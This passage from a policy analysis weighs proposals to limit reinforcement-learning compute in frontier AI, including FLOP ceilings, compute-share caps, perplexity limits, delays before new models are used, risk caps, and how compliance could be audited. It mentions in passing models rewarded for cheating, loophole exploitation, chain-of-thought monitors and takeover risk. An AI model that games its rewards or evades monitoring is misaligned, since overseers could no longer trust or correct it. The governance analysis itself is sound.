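A ceiling on total FLOP alone would not limit how developers divide compute among training methods. A developer with $10^{24}$ FLOP could use 90% of it for pretraining or 90% for RL. A tight ceiling might still reduce RL's share of compute as well as the amount, because *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that extra pretraining was the better use of a small budget. But if the ceiling did not count the compute already used to train existing models, a developer could start with a powerful pretrained model and use its whole allowance for RL.

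MIRI's draft deals with this by setting a lower ceiling for post-training, of $10^{23}$ FLOP. That is the closest any of the numerical proposals comes to a cap on RL, although it also covers supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. It would still permit a fair amount. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours. If each chip could perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and RL used 10 per cent of that, the run took about

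$$10^{5}\times 3{,}600\times 10^{14} = 3.6\times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which would fit within the post-training ceiling. The treaty would therefore end frontier RL but allow experiments on the scale of the largest published ones, under supervision.

The main objection is that a treaty this strict would stop the development of more capable general models by any method, including the safer ones that supporters of an RL limit want developers to switch to. MIRI would accept that because it regards all such development as too dangerous. Someone who thinks RL is the main problem would have to give up a great deal of harmless pretraining to get rid of it.

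### Capping compute for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggest capping "capabilities R&D" at 15 per cent of each company's compute from January 2027. The cap would cover all the compute a company uses to develop better models, including training runs, smaller experiments, data generation and coding by its existing models. In their illustration of a company without a cap, capabilities R&D takes 64 per cent of compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Companies would move the difference to serving customers, safety research and safeguards, and outside auditors would check their reports.

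This cap would cover RL along with pretraining. Larsen and Dean classify RL rollouts as internal inference, meaning work that a company's models do for the company itself. They count this inference towards the cap if it helps to produce more capable models. A rule that counted only the computing time spent updating a model would miss much of the computing time used in RL.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that post-training would take 55 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute at the end of 2026. Even if a company devoted its whole 15 per cent allowance to post-training, and did no pretraining or experiments at all, its post-training compute would fall to about 27 per cent of the earlier level. By Ord's figure of 15 points for each tenfold change in RL compute, the loss on a mathematics test would be

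$$15\times\log_{10}\frac{55}{15}\approx 8.5\ \text{points}$$

The loss could be larger on long agent tasks. In practice the company would need some of its allowance for other research, so RL compute would fall further. But the cap is a percentage, so a company that doubled its number of chips could double its RL compute without exceeding the cap.

Developers could get around the cap on reinforcement-learning compute through their customers. An outside company might rent a model, have it attempt thousands of tasks, grade the attempts and sell the results back to the developer as training data. All the attempts would be recorded as serving a customer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore recommends that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Larsen and Dean track how much of the compute used to serve customers feeds back into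 training, which is 2 per cent of compute in their illustration.

The earlier AI Futures Project proposal pursues the same goal by instead setting minimums for approved uses of compute. Companies would have to spend, for example, 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities. To discourage companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research, the rules would require them to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to find a better RL algorithm would therefore pay for the discovery but have to share it with its rivals. The group still assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them directly.

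If the government raised the minimum share of compute that companies must use to serve customers to 100 per cent, no compute would be left for RL or any other training. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a temporary pause that needs little preparation. Companies could soften its effect by generating training data in advance, including rollouts, though rollouts become less useful as the model that produced them becomes outdated.

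These limits could also restrict RL that makes models safer. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little, so that companies cannot avoid the cap by relabelling their work. They would exempt narrow safety activities. An RL run that taught a model to be truthful might qualify for the exemption, but one that taught it to write code without cheating would probably also make it a better programmer, and so would count toward the 15 per cent cap.

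Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their cap would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project has also pointed out that a constant percentage cap gains most of its extra time early, while models are relatively weak, but time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A company that left the scheme could also quickly move its chips back to research.

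### Limiting perplexity

A FLOP ceiling would not catch improvements that come from better algorithms rather than more compute. A limit on perplexity would, provided the improvement came in pretraining. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, measuring how well models predict would track new abilities at their source.

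Under this plan, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach some concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. A series of further limits would follow. Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit, but expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Larsen and colleagues note that he also has not named anyone to judge whether a company has complied.

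OpenAI's history suggests that a perplexity limit could miss much of a developer's progress. Mowshowitz reads the company's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have done almost nothing to slow the company while it built o1 and o3. Pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now.

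Kaplan's figures for individual models support the same point. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.90) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

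Companies would therefore have a strong reason to do more RL. Kaplan expects they might choose smaller pretrained models and train them more heavily afterwards, which he thinks could carry a greater risk of misalignment, according to 凤凰网科技. It is uncertain how far companies could get with RL. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of two models suggests that a company limited to the smaller one would need more than six times as much RL to match the larger, and might never match it. But Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build more capable systems under the limit.

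Developers could also manipulate perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model assigns probability zero to a correct token, and since $-\log 0$ is infinite, so is its perplexity. The model would pass any limit while being just as useful for almost every purpose. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but a company could make subtler changes to its data or training objective, and it might be hard to say whether these counted as cheating.

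Another difficulty is that research would continue while the limit held. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's point that companies could spend the time finding better training methods. If they later dropped the limit, they could apply all the accumulated improvements at once. Larsen and colleagues would like to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They still favour Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because it would slow progress somewhat and give the industry a standard that could later include limits on post-training.

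Kaplan would add such measures from the start, tracking the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on the finished model's capability would count gains from RL and pretraining equally, so it would remove the reason to shift towards RL but would not give companies a reason to shift away from it.

### Making new models wait

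Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more concerned about how quickly one generation of AI helps build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan with three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law hinders coordination. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

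None of these steps limits the amount of RL. The embedded evaluators come closest, because Amodei wants them to help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. For example, an evaluator could report that a company's RL environments were rewarding cheating, and the company could fix them without doing less RL.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. A company would at first have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

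During the wait, a company could do as much RL as it liked, but it would have to use its previous generation of models, instead of its new ones, to write training environments, look for loopholes in them and grade other models' attempts. The environments might improve more slowly, which would slow capability gains but could also leave more loopholes for models to exploit.

Lawmakers would have to word the rule carefully, because in RL each updated version of a model generates the rollouts that train the next. Read literally, the rule could require a wait after every update, which would make RL impossible, and Amodei plainly does not intend that. The rule would presumably apply once a training run had finished. But developers put the same pretrained model through many rounds of post-training, and they could disagree in good faith about when the run ended. If a specialist model made with RL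 was a significant advance, the company might also have to wait two or three months before training a final model to match it.

The effect of the wait depends heavily on how often it applies. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled a 60-to-90-day wait, generously assuming that it covered every incremental improvement from January 2027. The wait delayed an AI that could fully automate AI research by a median of about two months, and one that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the idea but wants a longer wait. The group had previously suggested, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier should be used for AI research.

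Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is more critical of the 14-day version. In an earlier essay, he compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add 84 days in all. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and argues that even a limited delay would stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

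### Limiting risk instead of speed

Under the AI Futures Project's most ambitious option, the government would cap the existential risk from each company's operations, for example at 1 per cent a month. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate that risk for the coming period. A company could use any training method as long as its estimated risk stayed below the cap.

A limit on assessed risk is the only one of the broader schemes that would give companies a clear reason to choose safer training even when it is less efficient. Suppose assessors put a company's monthly risk at 2 per cent if it relies on outcome-based RL and 0.5 per cent if it uses process-based RL, which needs ten times as much compute for the same capability. Without a limit, the company would probably choose outcome-based RL, because otherwise a rival that used it would overtake the company. With a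 1 per cent limit, neither could use outcome-based RL. The AI Futures Project argues that companies would then want to coordinate on algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, since these would lower each company's assessed risk. Its own examples include avoiding training against the chain of thought and forbidding long stretches of reasoning that people cannot interpret.

This system could lead to an RL limit even if no law specified one, but only if the assessors believed that less RL meant less risk. The evidence for that is thin, so assessors might disagree. One might require a company to cut its RL compute by 90%, while another might accept better graders instead. The AI Futures Project proposes averaging several assessors' estimates, which would reduce the influence of any one assessor, but the estimates would still rest on thin evidence.

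The threshold itself is uncomfortable. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1-0.99^{3\times 18}\approx 0.42$$

This is close to the roughly 40 per cent risk that the AI Futures Project uses in its example, compared with 75 per cent for development at full speed. It contrasts the monthly figure with the American aviation standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly limit also permits more total risk the longer development takes. If the same companies used their full allowance for three years, the chance of catastrophe would reach 66 per cent.

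Companies would press the assessors for favourable numbers, and a hostile government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is much harder to abuse in this way because an auditor can check a percentage. Even the group that made the best case for a risk limit does not want to start with one. Lifland favours caps on research compute, and his December response to Amodei links to a newer article from the group, whose title calls pacing by a risk limit "not the right way to pace right now".

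The proposals differ widely in what they would do to RL:

| Proposal | What it limits | Number or trigger | Who decides | Effect on RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, *Science* | Building capable long-term planning agents | Enough capability and a long enough planning horizon; no agreed number | Regulators | Prohibits RL for such agents; allows it for short tasks |
| MIRI's draft treaty | FLOP in a training run | Ban above $10^{24}$; monitoring from $10^{22}$; lower ceiling of $10^{23}$ for post-training | Governments, by treaty | Large cut, along with pretraining |
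| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capabilities research | 15 per cent from January 2027 | Companies at first, with auditors; possibly regulators later | Large cut, but companies choose the mix and the allowance grows with their chips |
| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Assessed existential risk | For example, 1 per cent a month | Government, using independent assessors | Cut if assessors consider RL riskier than its substitutes |
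| MAGIC | Advanced AI development outside one institution | Moratorium from the start | Member states | Depends on which architectures the consortium prefers |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Research related to a dangerous capability | A failed evaluation | Developers, an auditor or regulators, depending on the version | No cut until a model fails |
| Kaplan | Measures for limits on pretraining loss, finished capability, evasion of monitoring and AI-driven research | No number | Developers, with embedded auditors | Counts gains from RL; leaves the mix free |
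| Amodei | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days after training | Legislators and a government agency | Leaves the amount free; slows the making of environments and graders |
| Pachocki | Perplexity, with other measurements | First limit not set; lifted when monitoring reaches a milestone | Developers jointly | Probably an increase, unless the other measurements cover post-training |

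## Defining a limit and checking that it is kept

Developers who agreed to limit RL would need to define the limit so that each of them could follow it and an outsider could check compliance. In their 2023 online debate about imitation and process-based RL, Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about where to set the limit.

Cohen thought governments could outlaw advanced RL, meaning RL above some level of capability. He thought existing diplomacy and law enforcement were strong enough to stop any project with the capital to attempt it, and pointed out how few countries have nuclear weapons. He also expected AI to help with enforcement. A government could use a vast number of imitation-trained models to stop people from building the forbidden systems, so it would never have to compete with those systems.

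Christiano was fairly optimistic about international agreements too, but he thought "no RL" was a poor place to draw the line because other kinds of optimisation bring reward hacking back. For example, a program can search for plans that a learned model rates highly, a model can predict which actions would earn a high reward and take them, and a developer can train a model on its own best attempts. To prevent all of this, regulators would have to monitor every use of AI, not only training runs. Christiano thought "no big models" would be much easier to enforce and closer to the real problem, which he called "black-box end-to-end optimization".

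Cohen's later proposals depend less on whether a method is called RL. The *Science* article covers long-term planning agents however developers build them, and the Scientist AI design rules out selecting a predictor by its results, whether or not the selection uses RL.

Christiano's objection has held up well, because a rule that covered only the final model's training would miss most of the RL behind a model distilled from RL-trained specialists. His preferred limit, on model size, has held up less well. GPT-5 had a smaller base model than GPT-4.5, so a size limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. Size is still easy to measure, but limiting it alone would give developers a reason to do more RL.

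### What counts as reinforcement learning

A definition could cover all the computation a developer uses to generate a model's attempts, score them, and update any model in a way that depends on the scores. This includes the GRPO example and excludes pretraining on human text. Four common practices are harder to classify.

In expert iteration, the developer trains a model on its own best attempts. Under this definition the whole process is RL, because scores determine which attempts become training data, even though an inspector who looked only at the training job would see ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good solutions. That classification seems right, because the model is also trained on attempts that score well by cheating.

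The definition, though, also covers some harmless work if read strictly. A developer might have a model write practice questions for a school chemistry course, use another model to throw out the garbled ones, and train on the rest. This too involves generating, scoring and updating. Regulators could exempt filters that check only the quality of the writing and count those that check whether the model succeeded at a task. Some filters would still cause disputes, such as one that removed questions with wrong answers.

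Distillation makes it unclear which models' RL compute a limit should count. If each model had a limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP, a developer could train ten specialists up to the limit and then train a final model on their outputs. The final model would use no RL compute itself but would benefit from the $10^{24}$ FLOP used to train the specialists. A yearly limit on a company's total RL compute would count all ten specialists, but it would miss a teacher model that the company had trained before the limit began or that belonged to someone else. Counting the teacher's RL compute again for every student would close that gap, but it would make even a small, cheap student look like a frontier project. A more modest rule would require developers to declare which models had produced their training text.

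Search at the time of use, in which a grader picks one of many attempts at a customer's request, does not update the model. It can select for cheating, but counting it as RL would extend a limit on training to what customers may do with a finished model. Counting it would also restrict the extra inference that, by Ord's estimate, could make up for some of the lost RL. It seems more practical to exclude search until the developer trains a model on the winning answers, and then to count all the attempts, including the losing ones.

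When a company trains a model on its work for customers, the model's attempts come before the decision to train on them, which reverses the usual order. For example, a programmer asks for a change to some code and accepts or rejects the result, and the company records the computation as serving a customer. If the company trains on the accepted answers six months later, those answers become RL rollouts, and it would have to correct its earlier reports to keep the count accurate.

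Serving customers could produce large amounts of possible training data. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company moves compute out of capabilities research, which shrinks its own RL but raises the share of its compute used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

RLHF is a simpler case, because it is small enough to fit inside a general allowance. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that gives eight answers of 500 tokens to each of a million prompts. At 8 FLOP per parameter for generating each token and training on it, the total is

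$$8\times 10^{11}\times (10^{6}\times 8\times 500)=3.2\times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A single large reinforcement-learning run on coding tasks can use more than 100 times as much compute as RLHF. Regulators could therefore count all RLHF compute toward the limit and still leave room for it. They would not have to decide whether rewarding a well-argued legal memo teaches a model to behave well or makes it more capable.

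### Counting the operations

Whether a limit counts all three parts of RL makes a very large difference. Consider a run on a model with $10^{11}$ active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The developer has $10^{6}$ tasks and makes 64 rollouts of $10^{4}$ tokens for each. The model generates

$$10^{6}\times 64\times 10^{4}=6.4\times 10^{11}\ \text{tokens}$$

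Generating the tokens takes $2\times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, or $1.28\times 10^{23}$ in total. Updating the model on all of them takes $6\times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, or $3.84\times 10^{23}$ in total. The run therefore uses $5.12\times 10^{23}$ FLOP, three-quarters of it on updates.

If the developer trains only on the best rollout for each task, it trains on $10^{10}$ tokens and the updates take $6\times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Generation takes as much compute as before, since the model still produces all 64 million rollouts.

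| What the rule counts | Developer trains on all 64 rollouts | Developer trains on the best rollout only |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and updates | $5.12\times 10^{23}$ | $1.34\times 10^{23}$ |
| Updates only | $3.84\times 10^{23}$ | $6\times 10^{21}$ |

The largest figure is about 85 times the smallest, which is far out of proportion to the difference between the two kinds of run. They would not produce identical models, because a model that trains on every attempt also learns from its failures, but in both runs the scores on 64 million attempts determine what the model learns. MIRI's draft treaty would set a ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP for post-training. The run on best rollouts would use 6 per cent of that allowance if generation were not counted, but would exceed it if generation were included.

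Using a language model to score rollouts adds to the total. A grader as large as the main model would use another $1.28\times 10^{23}$ FLOP to read every rollout once, bringing the total to $6.4\times 10^{23}$. A safety monitor may also read the rollouts, which would add about $2.6\times 10^{22}$ FLOP at the 20 per cent overhead that OpenAI reported for its own monitoring. If monitoring compute counted towards the limit, developers could do more RL by monitoring less.

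Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, partly to avoid discouraging responsible efforts to reduce risk. For an RL limit, that aim would be a reason to count the compute used by the grader but exempt the compute used by the monitor. An auditor would then have to check that the monitor's judgements were never used in the reward.

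The unit matters too. Suppose each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and reaches 5 per cent of that speed when generating rollouts and 30 per cent when updating the model. In the run that trains on everything, generation would take about 711,000 GPU-hours and updates about 356,000. Generation would account for a quarter of the operations but two-thirds of the chip time. A limit in GPU-hours would therefore restrict generation more, and updates less, than a limit in FLOP.

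On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for research and development. The cap would cover training, experiments and running AI agents, with no separate limit for RL. The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but object to giving developers this choice, because they could pick whichever method gave the lowest figure, and those with a wide mix of chips would have the most room to do so.

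Lifland and colleagues are more worried about an exemption for models trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and they recommend removing or revising it. Pretraining the example model on 10 trillion tokens would take $6\times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the RL run would bring its total to about $6.5\times 10^{24}$, so the model and all 64 million of its rollouts would be exempt. As algorithms improve, more capable models will fit below the same threshold.

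### Compute disclosures

The most detailed plan for checking such a limit is Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, which Larsen and Dean designed for their cap on capabilities research. A company would regularly publish how it divided its computing among different kinds of work, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

The company begins by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the chip type, the GPU-hours, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also list the code and datasets used, any jobs or agents the job started, and any agent that launched it. When a model generates text, the log also records which model it was, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. It includes the text itself unless the customer's contract requires the company to keep no data.

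The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on NVIDIA's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers identify which jobs count as capabilities work, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle, for example because it was broken, held in reserve or not yet installed. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, 7 per cent of compute is idle, 4 per cent runs classifiers that detect misuse, and another 4 per cent goes to research that does not improve capabilities.

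The company might publish its figures every two weeks, with an explanation of its methods, an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the work it had labelled as non-capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 5 per cent of that compute really belonged to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 would come from the mislabelled part is

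$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

If only 1 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detecting a mislabelled project, because a reader would still have to recognise the error from the project's description.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their figures more carefully. These penalties would not rule out deception by executives, or by a group of employees acting without the leadership's knowledge.

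They also believe that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would put companies under great pressure to misreport. They argue that additional measures would let auditors limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. If that means 6 per cent of total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent, 40 per cent more than it reported. The same error would be more serious for a limit on RL alone. If the limit were 5 per cent of compute, a company that reported using 5 per cent could be using 11 per cent, more than double the limit. Nobody has yet tested the 6 per cent figure on a company that was trying to hide something, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

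If its entries were true, the log could distinguish RL from serving customers fairly well. Generating a rollout and answering a customer can involve the same model, the same chips and much the same operations, but they differ in who requested the text and what happened to it afterwards, and the log records both. Where contracts prevent the company from keeping customers' text, an auditor would have to rely on the account name, the number of tokens and the statement about training.

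Separating RL from the company's other internal work is harder. Larsen and Dean put RL rollouts in the same category as safety evaluations and the company's own coding agents. An evaluation can use the same tasks and grader as an RL run, and the only difference is that nobody uses the scores to update a model. An auditor of an RL limit would therefore have to trace which scores reached a training job. Larsen and Dean mostly avoid this problem because their cap covers nearly everything that improves capabilities.

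*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly any other limit would need disclosures like these too. A company could break even a rule that never mentions compute by using hardware the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the hardware they can see is doing what the company reports, and that there is no other hardware. For example, if new models had to go through a waiting period before doing AI research, auditors would have to check every internal job for restricted models and make sure that customers were not doing the research on the company's behalf.

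SB 27 would make such reports compulsory. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes independently verified monthly reports showing how a company divides its compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. But according to Lifland and colleagues, the bill would not require the verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit the figures, so it would have to trust what each company reported.

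### Inspectors inside the company

An auditor who sees only a log has to trust that its entries describe the work correctly. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators embedded in a company would have access like an employee's and could look at the work itself. They would also check whether the company was keeping its commitments and report incidents. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

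For an RL limit, an evaluator could trace a sample of compute log entries through the company's systems. If the company had logged a batch of generated text as a safety evaluation, the evaluator could read the code that launched it, find where the scores went, check whether any training job had used them, and ask the engineers who ran it. This is probably the most reliable way to tell RL from serving customers or from testing, because it shows what the computation was for. An evaluator could also judge whether a reward depended on results or on an overseer's opinion of each step, which a count of operations would not show.

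Such inspectors could also help with borderline cases. A written definition cannot anticipate every way of filtering a model's output, but someone who understood a company's methods could assess whether a new method did the same job as RL. But if teams of inspectors applied different standards, one company might get a larger allowance than another for the same work. The teams would need to share their decisions, which companies might resist because their training methods are valuable secrets.

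The main practical difficulty for embedded evaluators is the amount of work to inspect. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to review about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, and the example RL run would produce 64 million. Evaluators would therefore have to examine the training code and only a small sample of rollouts. They would also need a firm right to see how a model was trained, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked. Embedded evaluators cannot confirm on their own that a company has declared all its chips, because employee-like access does not cover hardware that most employees have never heard of.

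### Tracking the chips

Governments could look for undeclared hardware by following chips from the factory to the data centre. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power is suited to verification because inspectors can measure it through operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and because only a few companies have enough of it to matter. The brief adds that hardware-based verification is politically contested, partly because some countries already restrict exports of key chips.

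A register of chips would give an upper limit on the RL a company could do. Suppose a company had 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and RL used 10 per cent of that speed. If the company did nothing else for a day, it could perform

$$10^{5}\times 86{,}400\times 10^{14}\approx 8.6\times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is more than the whole example run. For a large company, the register's upper limit is therefore too high to show whether it is keeping to an RL limit, so inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding the chips as a separate problem from checking that known chips are not running a large training job.

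One way to restrict training without stopping developers from serving customers is to slow the connections between chips. Large training jobs constantly exchange data among many racks of servers, whereas a finished model can answer a customer by sending a little text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that run at internet speeds, such as 100 megabytes a second. Developers could instead keep the fast cables and let inspectors check the traffic with taps on them.

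This would slow RL wherever one group of racks updates the model and another generates the rollouts, since the updated parameters have to travel between them. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take half a second to send over the fast connection and 33 minutes over the slow one. Sending the whole model after each of 2,000 updates would take 46 days in total over the slow connection, instead of 17 minutes over the fast one.

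But the slow connection would also hinder pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot enforce a limit meant to exempt them. It also does little to distinguish rollouts from serving customers, because both send out only text. Inspectors might rerun a random sample of a data centre's declared work on their own machines to confirm that a particular model had produced a particular answer. That would show that the chips were generating text as declared, but not whether the company later scored the text and trained on it.

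None of the more precise tools is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that governments that wanted to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on. An RL limit therefore depends on these tools more than a complete pause does, because it is meant to leave data centres running. Satellites can help show that a building is using no power, but not which kind of training is happening inside.

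Inspections could fill part of the gap. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a proposed agreement that would let the United States and China order inspections, either at random or of sites that one of them suspected. Evidence at one site could reveal a larger operation spread over several. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret, but it assumes that large training runs are illegal. Under an RL limit, an inspector who found a busy cluster would still have to establish what it was being used for.

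### How growing compute weakens the checks

Checks that work when an agreement begins may not be good enough later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their models but keep acquiring chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the later the country that is behind starts a secret programme, the more chips it will have and the less time it will need to close the gap.

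In Gan's example, a secret programme that starts on the first day of the agreement takes 12 months to catch up. One that starts after a year takes 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years takes 5.74. The other country has that long to discover the cheating and respond. An inspection that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore catch the first programme in time, but not the later ones.

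Gan combines this shrinking window with the cost of monitoring. Let $w$ be the window in months and $m$ the rate at which monitoring would discover a secret programme, in expected findings per month. The agreement can hold only if some value of $m$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}\ \le\ m\ \le\ \frac{C-R}{\eta}$$

Here $C$ is what a country gains if both comply, $T$ is what it gains by cheating if the other does not respond, $R$ is what it gets if both race, and $\eta$ is the cost of each unit of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that makes cheating not worth the risk. The right side is the most monitoring a country would accept before it preferred to race.

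Gan sets $C=2.5$, $T=3.2$, $R=1.0$ and $\eta=27$. The logarithm is then 0.383 and the most that either country would pay for is 0.0556 findings per month, so the window has to be at least $0.383/0.0556\approx 6.89$ months. The window falls below that after 18.9 months, after which the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement voluntarily. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last for at least 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, neither country would enter the agreement.

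These dates are only illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and assumed that monitoring never raises a false alarm. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in Gan's simulation, a country that cheats from the start overtakes its paused rival, but the rival still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after it restarts. The direction of the result is more convincing than the timing because it held in every variation where the countries had any time to respond.

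The example also requires very little monitoring. At the start, 0.0319 findings per month are enough to deter cheating, although that rate gives only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. The countries in Gan's example accept this because they only need to make cheating unattractive on average. People who fear a single catastrophic violation would want much more monitoring. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a pause at a later stage, when AI could improve itself extremely fast, and warns that even a few days might be too long to detect a violation.

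Frontier developers are also more alike than the two countries in Gan's main example, which shortens the window further. A rival with equal compute that is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with such a rival could never begin at the original cost, but it could at half that cost. Gan also finds that a verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research would extend the window in the main example from 18.9 to 25.5 months by making compliance more valuable.

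Under an RL limit, unlike Gan's pause, developers would keep improving their pretrained models, which could make the problem worse. A better base model can reach the same score with less RL, as in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, so a secret run might need less RL even as the company's supply of chips grew.

Audit errors would also matter more. Suppose a forbidden RL run needs 12 per cent of a company's chips for a month when the agreement begins. If the company's computing power doubles every six months, the same run takes 6 per cent after half a year and 0.75 per cent after two years. Larsen and Dean hope auditors can achieve an error of about 6 per cent. To keep finding such a run, auditors would have to halve their error every six months, or the agreement would have to limit how many chips each company could add.

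## Why competing developers find it hard to hold back

Inspections can reveal that a developer has broken a limit on RL, but developers must first want an agreement and then find it worth keeping. A company that holds back alone may lose customers and its technical lead to rivals that don't. If they all hold back, each loses much less to its rivals and all face less danger.

### Two developers and a shared limit

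Suppose developers A and B can each either keep to a joint limit or train at full speed. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's, in arbitrary units. Gan assumed these payoffs for two countries considering a pause, but they illustrate the developers' problem equally well.

| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

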